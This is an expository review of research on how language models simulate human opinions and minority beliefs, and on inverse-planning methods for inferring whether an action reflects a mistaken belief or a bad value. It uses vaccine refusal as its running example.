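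Models can also agree with each other without conforming. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models agreed more than the human groups they were meant to reproduce. Hiding the other members' answers eliminated the consensus among models that answered directly, but barely reduced it among models that reasoned first, which tended to reach the same answer independently. On a disguised version of the task, which they could not solve from memory, they agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong, so a lone dissenter would probably have been right to disagree.

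Giving copies of one model different identities may not create much real disagreement. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) connected 48 copies of a small Llama model and had them judge medical claims. Calling one copy a physician and another a mathematician hardly changed how far the group's consensus moved. Mixing in models with different specialist training had a much larger effect.

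### Where minority views disappear

Simulated groups often contain too little disagreement from the start. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that models' answers vary much less than people's on many social issues, so minority views within a group are neglected or disappear. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models answered questionnaires about work performance and engagement, and the standard deviation of the median model's answers was about half that of people's.

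Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, blame this flattening partly on training that rewards a model for predicting the likelier text. But that cannot be the whole explanation. If 80% of texts in some context express A, and a model gives A the probability q, its average training loss is

L(q) = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.8, so basic training rewards a model for giving the minority view a 20% probability. Flattening is more likely when a system always outputs the likeliest answer, or when later training favours one kind of reply. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models described American opinion much better when asked for probabilities than for single answers.

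Models can represent minority views poorly even when those views are in their input. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked participants whether their opinion was a minority one. Models then summarised all the opinions, and every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well. Some of this is unavoidable, because there is more reason for a short summary to include a view that 500 people hold than one that five people hold. Still, somebody using such a summary to learn what the public thinks could miss a rare but correct objection.

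### What one belief reveals about others

An assistant usually knows more about its users than their demographics, because users tell it what they think. One opinion can help predict a person's others. In a belief network, each point is a belief, and links connect beliefs that the same people tend to hold.

Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true). A statistical method called factor analysis sorted the statements into nine clusters, such as the supernatural, religion and health. The researchers asked models to play each respondent, and measured the average distance between the model's ratings and the real ones. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on some of the clusters, where lower is better:

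| Cluster | Demographics only | Plus one belief from the cluster | Plus the person's actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts, aliens and astrology | 1.46 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Religion | 1.68 | 1.31 | 0.03 |
| Conspiracy theories | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.14 |
| Health | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| Claims associated with Donald Trump | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| Average of all nine | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.12 |

Learning that someone believed in communication with the dead helped the model predict whether they believed in out-of-body travel. Learning a belief from a different cluster didn't help, and the average error stayed at 1.35. The gains also varied by subject and model. Learning one health belief barely helped GPT-4o mini predict the others, but it reduced a small Llama model's error from 1.50 to 1.07.

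GPT-4o mini could nearly always report an unusual belief once the prompt stated it (last column). The exception is the Trump cluster, which includes statements that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and that the Nazis murdered about six million Jews. Perhaps the model resisted saying that someone denied these facts even when the prompt said so, much as models on the KaBLE benchmark refused to acknowledge users' false beliefs.

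The survey also shows how easily researchers can confuse unusual beliefs with false ones. Agreement with its statements is meant to indicate what Chuang and colleagues call the "rational/consensus ground truth", yet one of the statements is "God does not exist". That is not the consensus among Americans, most of whom believe in God, and no agreed facts settle the question. The wording doesn't affect the errors in the table, which compare the model's answers with each respondent's own, but it would matter to anyone who used the ratings to measure how rational people are.

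Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested whether a model could recognise links between opinions on different subjects. In their survey of 376 Americans, support for prioritising climate change correlated with the view that more guns are bad for society (r = 0.58). They gave GPT-4o one answer at a time and had it predict another. Its estimated correlations largely followed the real pattern (r = 0.77), almost as closely for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning (r = 0.72).

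This ability could help an assistant talk to the parent who refuses a vaccine. Ma and Powell describe earlier research in which people's intentions to vaccinate were related to their views on the vaccine's danger and effectiveness, and to their ideas about natural and artificial things and about "balance" in the body. An assistant that knew of these links could ask the parent about those ideas instead of repeating safety statistics.

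### Assigning someone the whole package

The same knowledge becomes stereotyping when a model treats a tendency as a rule. Suppose half of a population holds view A, half holds view B, and the two have a correlation of r. Then the share of people with view A who also hold B is

(1 + r) / 2

At a correlation of 0.58, 79% of people with view A also hold B, so assuming that they all do would be wrong about one person in five. At a correlation of 0.2, it would be wrong about two in five.

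Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o's estimated correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the human ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. Their method probably exaggerates the difference. For each pair of statements, they correlated five possible answers to one with GPT-4o's single best guess about the other. If that guess rises steadily across the five answers, the correlation is close to 1, even if each rise is small. People who give the same first answer give many different second answers, which weakens the human correlations.

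*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) avoided this problem by drawing an answer for each simulated person and comparing the resulting population with a real one. The table gives the results, as multiples of the human value, for a survey on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' health care.

| | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
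|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

The simulated Democrats and Republicans were too similar to others in their own party and too different from those in the other party. Real voters form many opinions issue by issue. Consistent ideologies are most common among people who follow politics closely, but the models simulated almost everyone as one of these people.

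GPT-6.1 Sol, the only leading closed model in the study, had the most extreme results. But it answered all the questions for each person at once and with little reasoning, which may have made its later answers more consistent with its earlier ones. The comparison therefore can't show that stronger models stereotype more.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem with different models and surveys. They measured the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

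η² = variation between groups / total variation

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' opinions on gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. On the World Values Survey, most models also exaggerated how much a person's country determines their values. Such models would be especially likely to attribute the wrong beliefs to a non-religious user from a religious country.

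Models do not exaggerate every group difference. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) examined people's tendency to rate news headlines as more accurate when the headlines favour their own political side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of the human gap in ratings and a Gemma model only 36%, while a Llama model showed no gap. Judging a headline is a different task from stating an opinion, and these models may also stereotype less.

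Bang and colleagues found that making answers more random weakened the excessive correlations but led the simulated people to contradict themselves when asked again. Their own method gives each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and stable departures from the party line. This produced a more realistic population and made the answers much less erratic than added randomness did. But the method assigns the departures at random, so it can show that some Republicans support a climate policy, while identifying which ones requires information about the individuals.

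Even that information may not be enough. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models on individuals' answers to political questions. A model might argue convincingly in line with someone's opinion on one topic and then get their opinion on another wrong. On one data set, the models also predicted the opinions of people on the left better than those of people in the centre or on the right, which may reflect the models' own leanings or a difference in how predictable these groups are.

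The safest way for an assistant to use a belief network is to choose what to ask the user. For example, if a parent mentions homeschooling, that is evidence about their views on vaccines. But fewer than half of the homeschooling parents in the KFF survey had skipped or delayed a vaccine, so an assistant that assumed a homeschooling parent had done so would be wrong more often than right.

### Conspiracy theories

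Questionnaires about conspiracy theories mix claims that hardly anyone accepts with suspicions that many people share. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, gave 126 such items to four open-weight models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' average agreement was 3.8 for the idea that the truth is hidden from the public and 2.2 for claims about UFOs and aliens. People in an earlier study also moderately agreed that the truth is hidden. A high score on such an item therefore does not show that a belief is unusual. The belief may not even be false, because governments and companies sometimes hide things.

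Corso and colleagues could easily push the models towards conspiratorial answers by adding a few such beliefs to the prompt. This shows that the models can answer from that point of view, but not that they answer as real believers would. People who distrust scientists may have no interest in UFOs, and a model that moves towards every conspiracy theory at once would be giving them beliefs they may not hold. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, a 2026 study, compared simulated and real susceptibility to misinformation. Its title suggests that models make a related mistake by giving too much weight to a person's attitudes and too little to their social network. A model with these biases could account for someone's distrust of doctors but not for the fact that everyone they trust has told them the same story.

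### Reasons the believer would accept

A model might correctly identify a person's belief but explain it in a way that person would reject. For example, a model that tells a parent "You oppose the vaccine because you don't understand science" has identified the parent's belief but not the parent's reasons for it.

Wang and colleagues asked 3,200 participants open questions about subjects such as immigration and life as a woman in America. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then had models answer as a member of a group and checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or those of outsiders.

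For several groups, the models' answers resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see "the images of crowds at the border", as if blindness must shape every opinion a blind person holds. Answers about the experience of having impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures of similarity). Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because people outside a group often write the text that mentions it, while members seldom state their identity when they write. The models date from 2023, and the effect was weak or absent for some groups and questions.

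The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter standard, the ideological Turing test. LessWrong's *ideological turing tests* quotes his proposal, in which Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room and answer questions from liberal readers. The readers would then vote on who was not really a liberal. Someone who passes can state the other side's view in terms its holders accept, without agreeing with it.

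People can represent their political opponents' beliefs better than political hostility might suggest. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* bases the finding in its title on a study with 1,648 participants. PsyPost's *can you think like your political opponent* reports that psychologists at the University of Sheffield ran a similar test on veganism and other divisive subjects in Britain.

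None of the studies of models described here asked believers to judge in this way. The closest was Asghari and Bialy's *Triangles, Justice, and AI Testing Large Language Models' Comprehension of Political Ideologies*, which asked seven models to apply John Rawls's and Robert Nozick's theories of justice to a society of sentient geometric shapes, a case unlikely to have appeared in their training data. One model showed a sophisticated understanding, while others gave confused or generic answers. But applying a published theory is easier than giving the reasons of someone whose beliefs come from a church, a family or a bad experience with a doctor.

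Passing Caplan's test would not settle whether a model can represent minority beliefs either, because a model could pass by giving the most typical liberal or libertarian answer. That would show it understood the ideology, but the answer might not describe the beliefs of a user who combines them in an unusual way. In a more suitable test, a model would talk with one person and then explain that person's belief, and the person would judge whether the explanation was right.

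## Why can one action point to either a mistaken belief or a bad value?

Often an observer knows only what a person did, such as a parent refusing a vaccine, and has to infer both the belief and the value behind the action. A model that is talking with the person can ask for their reasons.

### Two unknowns and one action

In the standard model of rational choice, a person picks the action with the highest expected value. If b(s) is the probability they give to each way the world might be, and v(a, s) is how much they would value the result of action a in that case, then

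EV(a) = Σₛ b(s) × v(a, s)

Suppose a parent's decision to vaccinate their child depends on w, the weight they give to the child's health, and Δ, the effect they expect the vaccine to have on it. They vaccinate if w × Δ is positive and refuse if it is negative. Because only the product matters, different combinations of value and belief can lead to the same choice. A loving parent who expects the vaccine to do harm refuses, since w is positive and Δ is negative. A parent who wants to hurt the child and knows that the vaccine protects also refuses, because w is negative and Δ is positive.

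The same ambiguity arises when comparing two loving parents. One puts the chance of a serious reaction at 20% and counts it as a loss of 10. The other puts the chance at 2% and counts it as a loss of 100. For both, the possible reaction lowers the expected value of vaccinating by 2, so an observer can't tell from a refusal alone whether a parent overestimates the risk or is unusually afraid of a reaction.

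In fact, an observer can swap a person's belief for almost any other and adjust the values to compensate. If b′ gives some probability to every possibility that b does, then the values

v′(a, s) = b(s) × v(a, s) / b′(s)

give every action exactly the same expected value as before. Watching the person choose among more of these actions would not help unless the observer also assumed something about which beliefs or values people are likely to have.

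### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of belief and value after the observer has seen the action:

P(b, v | a) = P(a | b, v) × P(b, v) / P(a)

P(b, v) is the prior, how common the observer thought that combination was before seeing the action. P(a | b, v) is the likelihood, the chance that someone with that belief and that value would act this way. P(a) is the overall chance of the action, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the probability of a value on its own, the observer adds up the results for that value across all the beliefs.

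Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of parents care about their child's health and 5% are indifferent. In both groups, 10% think a vaccine is harmful. A caring parent who thinks it is harmful refuses it with probability 0.9. A caring parent who thinks it is safe refuses it with probability 0.02, perhaps because they dread needles. An indifferent parent refuses it, or never gets round to it, with probability 0.3 whatever they believe.

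| Parent | Prior | Chance of refusing | Prior × chance | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring, thinks it harmful | 9.5% | 0.9 | 8.55% | 72.7% |
| Caring, thinks it safe | 85.5% | 0.02 | 1.71% | 14.5% |
| Indifferent, thinks it harmful | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.15% | 1.3% |
| Indifferent, thinks it safe | 4.5% | 0.3 | 1.35% | 11.5% |

If the parent refuses, the probability that they are indifferent rises from 5% to about 13%. So refusing is some evidence of a bad value, but by far the most likely explanation is still that the parent cares and has a mistaken belief.

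Now take an observer who assumes that everyone thinks the vaccine safe. Only the second and fourth rows exist for this observer, apart from a small change in their priors, and the probability of indifference comes out at

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 44%

This observer has the right priors about how many parents care and does the arithmetic correctly. The whole difference comes from ignoring the possibility that the parent disagrees about the facts. The opposite assumption, that everyone who refuses thinks the vaccine is harmful, would be too charitable and give an estimate below 2%.

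More evidence can make the first mistake worse. Suppose the same parent refuses a second vaccine, with the same chances as before, and holds the same belief about both vaccines. The observer who considers both beliefs now thinks indifference *less* likely, at 5.5%, because an indifferent parent would probably have accepted at least one vaccine. The observer who assumes that everyone thinks vaccines are safe raises their estimate of indifference from 44% to 92%.

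The example simplifies by treating beliefs and values as independent. An indifferent parent may never have looked into the vaccine's safety, and someone who distrusts doctors may be quicker to believe that it is harmful. The prior P(b, v) can include such links, but then the observer needs to know how strong they are.

### Where the likelihoods come from

In real situations, observers aren't given the likelihood of an action under each combination of beliefs and values. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people estimate these likelihoods from their understanding of how others plan. In planning, a person uses their beliefs and goals to choose an action. Inverse planning works backwards from the action to the beliefs and values that best explain it.

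Since people don't always choose the best option, these models usually make better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(a | b, v) ∝ exp(β × EV(a))

If β is zero, the person acts at random. As β grows, they more reliably choose the action they believe is best. EV(a) uses the person's belief, not the observer's.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested a fuller version in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their story, a student leaves his office to get lunch from one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has only two spots where trucks can park. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

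Most people who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner, though it is not in the scene. An observer who assumed he knew where every truck was could not reach that conclusion. That observer would expect him to stop at once if he wanted Korean food, and to stay at the Lebanese truck if he wanted Lebanese food, so his detour would look like a random error.

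The model infers the student's beliefs before and after looking (b₀ and b₁), his values (v), what he saw (o) and the state of the world (s), all at once:

P(b₀, b₁, v, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, v) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, v, s)

- P(a | b₁, v) covers planning. A hungry student takes a short route to the best truck he expects to find.
- P(b₁ | o, b₀) covers learning. Once he has looked round the corner, he stops believing that the Mexican truck is there.
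- P(o | s) covers perception. He sees whatever is in his line of sight and nothing behind the building.
- P(b₀, v, s) is the prior over what he believed at the start, what he likes and where the trucks are.

Baker and colleagues showed people 73 such scenes and had them rate how much the student wanted each food and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The table gives the correlations between people's average ratings and those of the full model and three simpler ones.

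| Model | Wants | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes that walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues from his movements | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Because the second model left out false beliefs, it did badly at judging what the student believed, as expected, but it also got worse at judging what he *wanted*. The vaccine example shows the same kind of error. The last row is a reason for caution, because a set of simple cues ("he walked towards it, so he thought it was there") predicted people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did. But the researchers had to fit ten weights to get that result, and the cues did worst of all at predicting judgements about wants.

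In a second experiment, participants knew which food the agent preferred but couldn't see where the food carts were, and had to infer their locations from the agent's route. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement cues. So the same reasoning that uncovers a false belief can let an observer learn from someone better informed. If a user asks a chatbot with an old knowledge cutoff what will happen in Venezuela now that Maduro has been captured, the chatbot could infer that the capture probably took place, because the question makes most sense if it did.

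These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no real beliefs to infer.

### Ignorance and temptation

People can act against their own values because of temptation as well as false beliefs. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and an observer who assumed that people do what they value would conclude that this person values smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that accounts for both false beliefs and temptation.

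They represented temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d steps away counts for only

1 / (1 + k × d)

of its full value. A person who discounts like this may prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, then take the \$100 when the thirtieth day comes. Some people foresee this weakness in themselves and plan around it, while others don't.

In one of their examples, a man walks to a vegetarian café by a roundabout route. He may be avoiding the doughnut shop on the direct route because he knows he would give in. But his route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed today, so he may have wanted noodles and gone to the café only when he found the shop shut. The model's inferences about his beliefs and values therefore depend on each other. If he was confident that the noodle shop was open, he must have wanted noodles quite a lot, or he would have gone elsewhere. If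 he knew it was closed, his route is no evidence of whether he likes noodles.

Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of two such walks in their own words. Few explanations fell outside the categories the model could represent. People mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also assigned these explanations higher probabilities. But when 120 other participants learned that the walker knew all the facts, and saw him choose the café twice beforehand, they rated temptation the most plausible explanation.

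In a third experiment, the person's most frequent choice conflicted with their likely preference. Fifty people saw someone go to a doughnut shop twice and a café once, taking a detour to the café that avoided the doughnuts. The model gave a 59% probability that this person really preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed. The researchers treat this as a majority, but the margin of error is seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that many people don't assume that what someone chooses most often is what they value most.

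### Mistaken beliefs about how actions work

The student was wrong about where a truck was. People can also be wrong about what their own actions will do, as when a driver brakes hard on ice because they expect the car to stop. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring such beliefs, which assumes that a person's actions would be nearly optimal if the world worked the way the person thinks it does.

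Reddy and colleagues began with simulated users on a seven-by-seven grid whose buttons did not do what the users thought. A user might press "left" and move down. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. Standard methods relied on the assumption that the users knew the controls, so they produced the wrong goals. When the researchers inferred what the users thought the buttons did before applying the same methods, they recovered the goals accurately.

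The researchers still had to separate beliefs from values. If an observer watches a person attempt only one task, a belief that every button leads straight to the target explains anything the person does. The researchers therefore used many tasks with goals they already knew. One set of beliefs about the buttons then had to explain the attempts to reach all of the targets, which ruled out the absurd beliefs. A rival method that inferred goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

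They then tested the method on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. The method found that their actions would have made sense in a slower version of the game, as if they underestimated the strength of gravity. An observer who assumed that the players understood the game's physics might have concluded instead that they wanted to crash or didn't care.

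To test whether this was useful, the researchers had a program work out where a player seemed to expect the craft to go next, then fire whichever thrusters would take it there. Players landed successfully far more often with this help. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The result supports the method but does not prove that the players held mistaken beliefs, because nobody could check the inferred beliefs against the real ones. The assistance also made the craft move about 30% more slowly, which might have helped players who understood the physics but couldn't react in time. Reddy and colleagues note that people may plan with a simplified picture of the world even when they know better.

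Another way to choose between the two explanations is to decide in advance how well informed the person probably is. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a demonstrator who values an outcome highly is hard to tell from one who is falsely optimistic about reaching it. Their prior includes a parameter, λ, that sets how accurate they assume the demonstrator's beliefs are. A high λ worked well in their tests on simulated robots, and it suits an expert who knows the system. For a member of the public who has misunderstood something, it would favour unusual values as the explanation, as happens with the observer who gives a 44% probability that the parent is indifferent.

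### Judging what people say about beliefs

People usually say that someone "thinks the key might be in box 2" or "didn't know the shop was closed" rather than giving a probability. A listener then has to decide whether the person's behaviour supports the statement. Two studies extended inverse planning to statements of this kind.

In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a hundred people watched a player move through a maze towards one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys were in closed boxes. If the player needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, they probably don't believe that box 1 contains one. The paper's Bayesian model rated statements about the player's beliefs and judged which gem was the goal. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.92 for the statements and 0.93 for the goal. A simpler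 model, which assumed that the player always moves closer to the gem, reached only 0.04 on the statements because it could not explain why a player would walk away from a gem to fetch a key.

The player in that study always knew where the keys were, so none of the beliefs was false. The same team's *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) let the player be mistaken or unsure. One group of participants wrote statements, and another group rated them. The model translates each statement into a claim about the probabilities the player assigns. "Believes" means the player assigns a probability of at least 75%, "might" at least 20%, and "must" at least 95%. The researchers chose these thresholds to fit people's ratings.

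Suppose the player walks past two boxes to open box 3 and finds it empty. The statement that the player thought the key *must* be in box 3 becomes more probable as they approach the box. It remains so after they open it, because the statement is about what they believed before. The model's ratings correlated highly with people's, including for statements about false beliefs, while GPT-4o's and Gemini Pro's ratings of the same scenes did not match people's well. The comparison is weak evidence about current assistants, because those language models are now old and had to interpret pictures of a maze as well as the player's mind.

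### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

All these models have built-in assumptions about how people plan. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a system would need such assumptions even if it were powerful enough to watch a person in every possible situation and choose the simplest explanation for their behavior.

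They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which records how much the person wants each result, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses of memory. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, then an explanation fits when

p(R) = π

Even an observer who knows π perfectly, and so has nothing left to learn from watching, will find that many pairs fit.

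| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Ordinary things such as health and money | Fairly sensibly, with some mistakes |
| The exact opposite of those things | Just as badly as an ordinary person plans well |
| To do precisely what they do, for its own sake | Perfectly |
| To avoid precisely what they do | As badly as possible |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed routine that ignores their wants |

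Most people would accept only the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations would not select it. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce π, and a program that already contains π needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the last three rows, so those three are about as simple as an explanation that fits can be. The second row is almost exactly as simple as the first, because it differs only by a minus sign in front of p and another in front of R.

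They argue that the first row is probably more complex than the last three, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. This part is a conjecture they don't prove. The other results assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could always design one in which the ordinary explanation is short. But the problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the ordinary explanation were as simple as its rivals, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it to its exact opposite.

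Their poker example shows the role of false beliefs. Alice holds a full house, and only one very unlikely hand would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money, and has judged from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to charm him, and has judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two values are opposites, but each makes the call sensible when combined with a different belief.

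If Alice were a computer program, an observer might settle the matter by reading the code to see whether she estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. But the observer would need to know what the parts of the program mean, and researchers face the same difficulty with probes. If Alice were human, the observer could watch what she does when she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would normally work, but only because we already assume that Alice is broadly sensible and wants roughly the same thing whether or not she can see the cards.

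*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two hypotheses make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability. This hardly matters if the goal is only prediction, since either hypothesis would do. But an assistant has to act on one of them, and if it chose the one with the reversed values, it would work against the person it was supposed to help.

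### Learning people's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated how few assumptions about human biases an AI system needs. They begin with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that attributed this behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

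They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, then used it to infer what the demonstrator wanted. They did not tell the system which mistakes to expect. The demonstrators were simulated agents on a grid. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some misjudged how likely their moves were to go wrong. The score below is the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

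| What the system assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator plans perfectly | 67% |
| The demonstrator plans well, with random errors | 80% |
| Nothing about planning, but it knows the goals in some tasks | 90% |
| The demonstrator is close to rational, as a starting point | 86% |
| Neither known goals nor a rational starting point | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, provided the system had something to start from. Without a starting point, it learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. Yet this version, shown in the last row, was the best at predicting what they would do. With a demonstrator who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of the actions on new grids, while the version that started from near-rationality predicted 64%. Armstrong and Mindermann would expect this pattern, and it means that a system's success at predicting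 people is not evidence that it has understood their values.

The neural network's flexibility lowered its score. For the perfect demonstrator, it scored about 87%, compared with 98% for a system with an exact model of the demonstrator's planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least with the methods of the time, a system needs both learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. They did not test human demonstrators, and their method assumes that a person has the same biases in every similar task.

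### What breaks the tie

People routinely tell when a friend is mistaken rather than hostile, so the ambiguity must be manageable. The table uses the vaccine example to show how much different kinds of evidence help. Each row adds one fact to the refusal, and the numbers are again invented.

| What the observer also learns | Probability that the parent is indifferent |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 13% |
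| The parent takes the child to regular check-ups | 5% |
| The parent misses the check-ups | 51% |
| The parent says the vaccine is harmful | 8% |
| Half the people in the parent's community think it harmful | 3% |
| Only 1% of the people in the parent's community think it harmful | 35% |

In the check-up rows, 90% of caring parents and 30% of indifferent ones are assumed to attend, whatever they think of the vaccine. A further action helps most when it depends on the value in question and not on the disputed belief, so we can learn more about whether the parent cares from a check-up than from another vaccine appointment. Reddy and colleagues did the reverse, holding the goals fixed to learn about the beliefs.

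A stated reason is weaker evidence when it is also a convenient excuse. The 8% assumes that every refusing parent who thinks the vaccine is harmful says so, and that half of the others give the same reason. The figure would fall below 2% if none of the others gave that reason, and would stay at 13% if all of them did, because the statement would then carry no information. An assistant can therefore learn a lot by asking a parent who has nothing to gain from lying, and more by asking questions whose answers would be hard to make up.

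The last two rows change what the parent has probably heard, which plays the same role as the student's line of sight. The parent's belief is much harder to establish than whether a building hides a truck, because the parent may have read the official advice and distrusted it. An observer who checks only whether the information was available could wrongly conclude that the parent believed it.

All of this evidence relies on assumptions about human nature: that most parents love their children, that people usually do what they think will serve their aims, and that the same person wants similar things from one week to the next. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, because observers often agree about who is being irrational even though they could never work this out from behaviour alone. This agreement has limits, and they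 cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational.

The developers of an AI system have to supply such assumptions or let the system absorb them from people. A language model may well absorb many of them, since much of what people write explains why somebody did something. It could pick up people's errors the same way, including correspondence bias, the tendency to explain an action by a person's character and neglect the situation.

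## How often do moral disagreements rest on facts, and when does a false belief excuse?

Two people who disagree about spanking may want the same thing for children but disagree about whether spanking teaches a child to behave or only frightens the child. That is a disagreement about facts, which evidence could resolve. Or they may agree about the effects, but one of them cares less about the child's pain. Psychologists disagree about how often moral conflicts rest on facts, and philosophers disagree about when a false belief excuses someone who does harm.

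### When a new fact changes the verdict

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues use the term "informational assumptions" for beliefs about how the world works that shape a person's moral judgments. Cecilia Wainryb studied their role in 1991 by asking children, adolescents and young adults about acts such as a father spanking his son. Those who approved of the spanking generally thought it helped the child learn, and their judgments tended to change when she asked them to suppose that it didn't. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about what spanking does. But people may be poor judges of what they would think if the facts were different, and some may have changed their answers only to seem consistent.

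An experiment with younger children provides cleaner evidence because only the facts varied. *Mechanisms of Moral Development* (Rottman and Young, 2015) describes how researchers told the children about an unusual animal that feels pain when someone pets it. The children judged petting it to be wrong. When hitting an animal gave it pleasure, they judged hitting to be acceptable. Nobody has a political or religious stake in an imaginary animal, though, so the result doesn't show that facts have the same influence in disputes people care about.

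### Who seems vulnerable to harm?

*Moral Disagreement across Politics* (Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues) applies the idea to liberals and conservatives in the United States. It argues that everyone condemns acts that seem to harm someone vulnerable, but that liberals and conservatives disagree about who is vulnerable. The paper disputes moral foundations theory, which holds that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and purity. A later version of the manuscript is titled *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2025).

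In one study, about 900 Americans rated how vulnerable various people and things were to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. They also judged acts such as reporting a family of illegal immigrants to the police or burning a Bible for fun. The last column shows how much of the variation in these judgments the vulnerability ratings explained after the researchers accounted for political ideology and answers to a moral foundations questionnaire.

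| Rated for vulnerability | Correlation with conservatism | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | −0.36 | 10% |
| Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | −0.47 | 5% |
| Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 0.29 | 2% |
| God, Jesus, the Bible | 0.26 | 4% |

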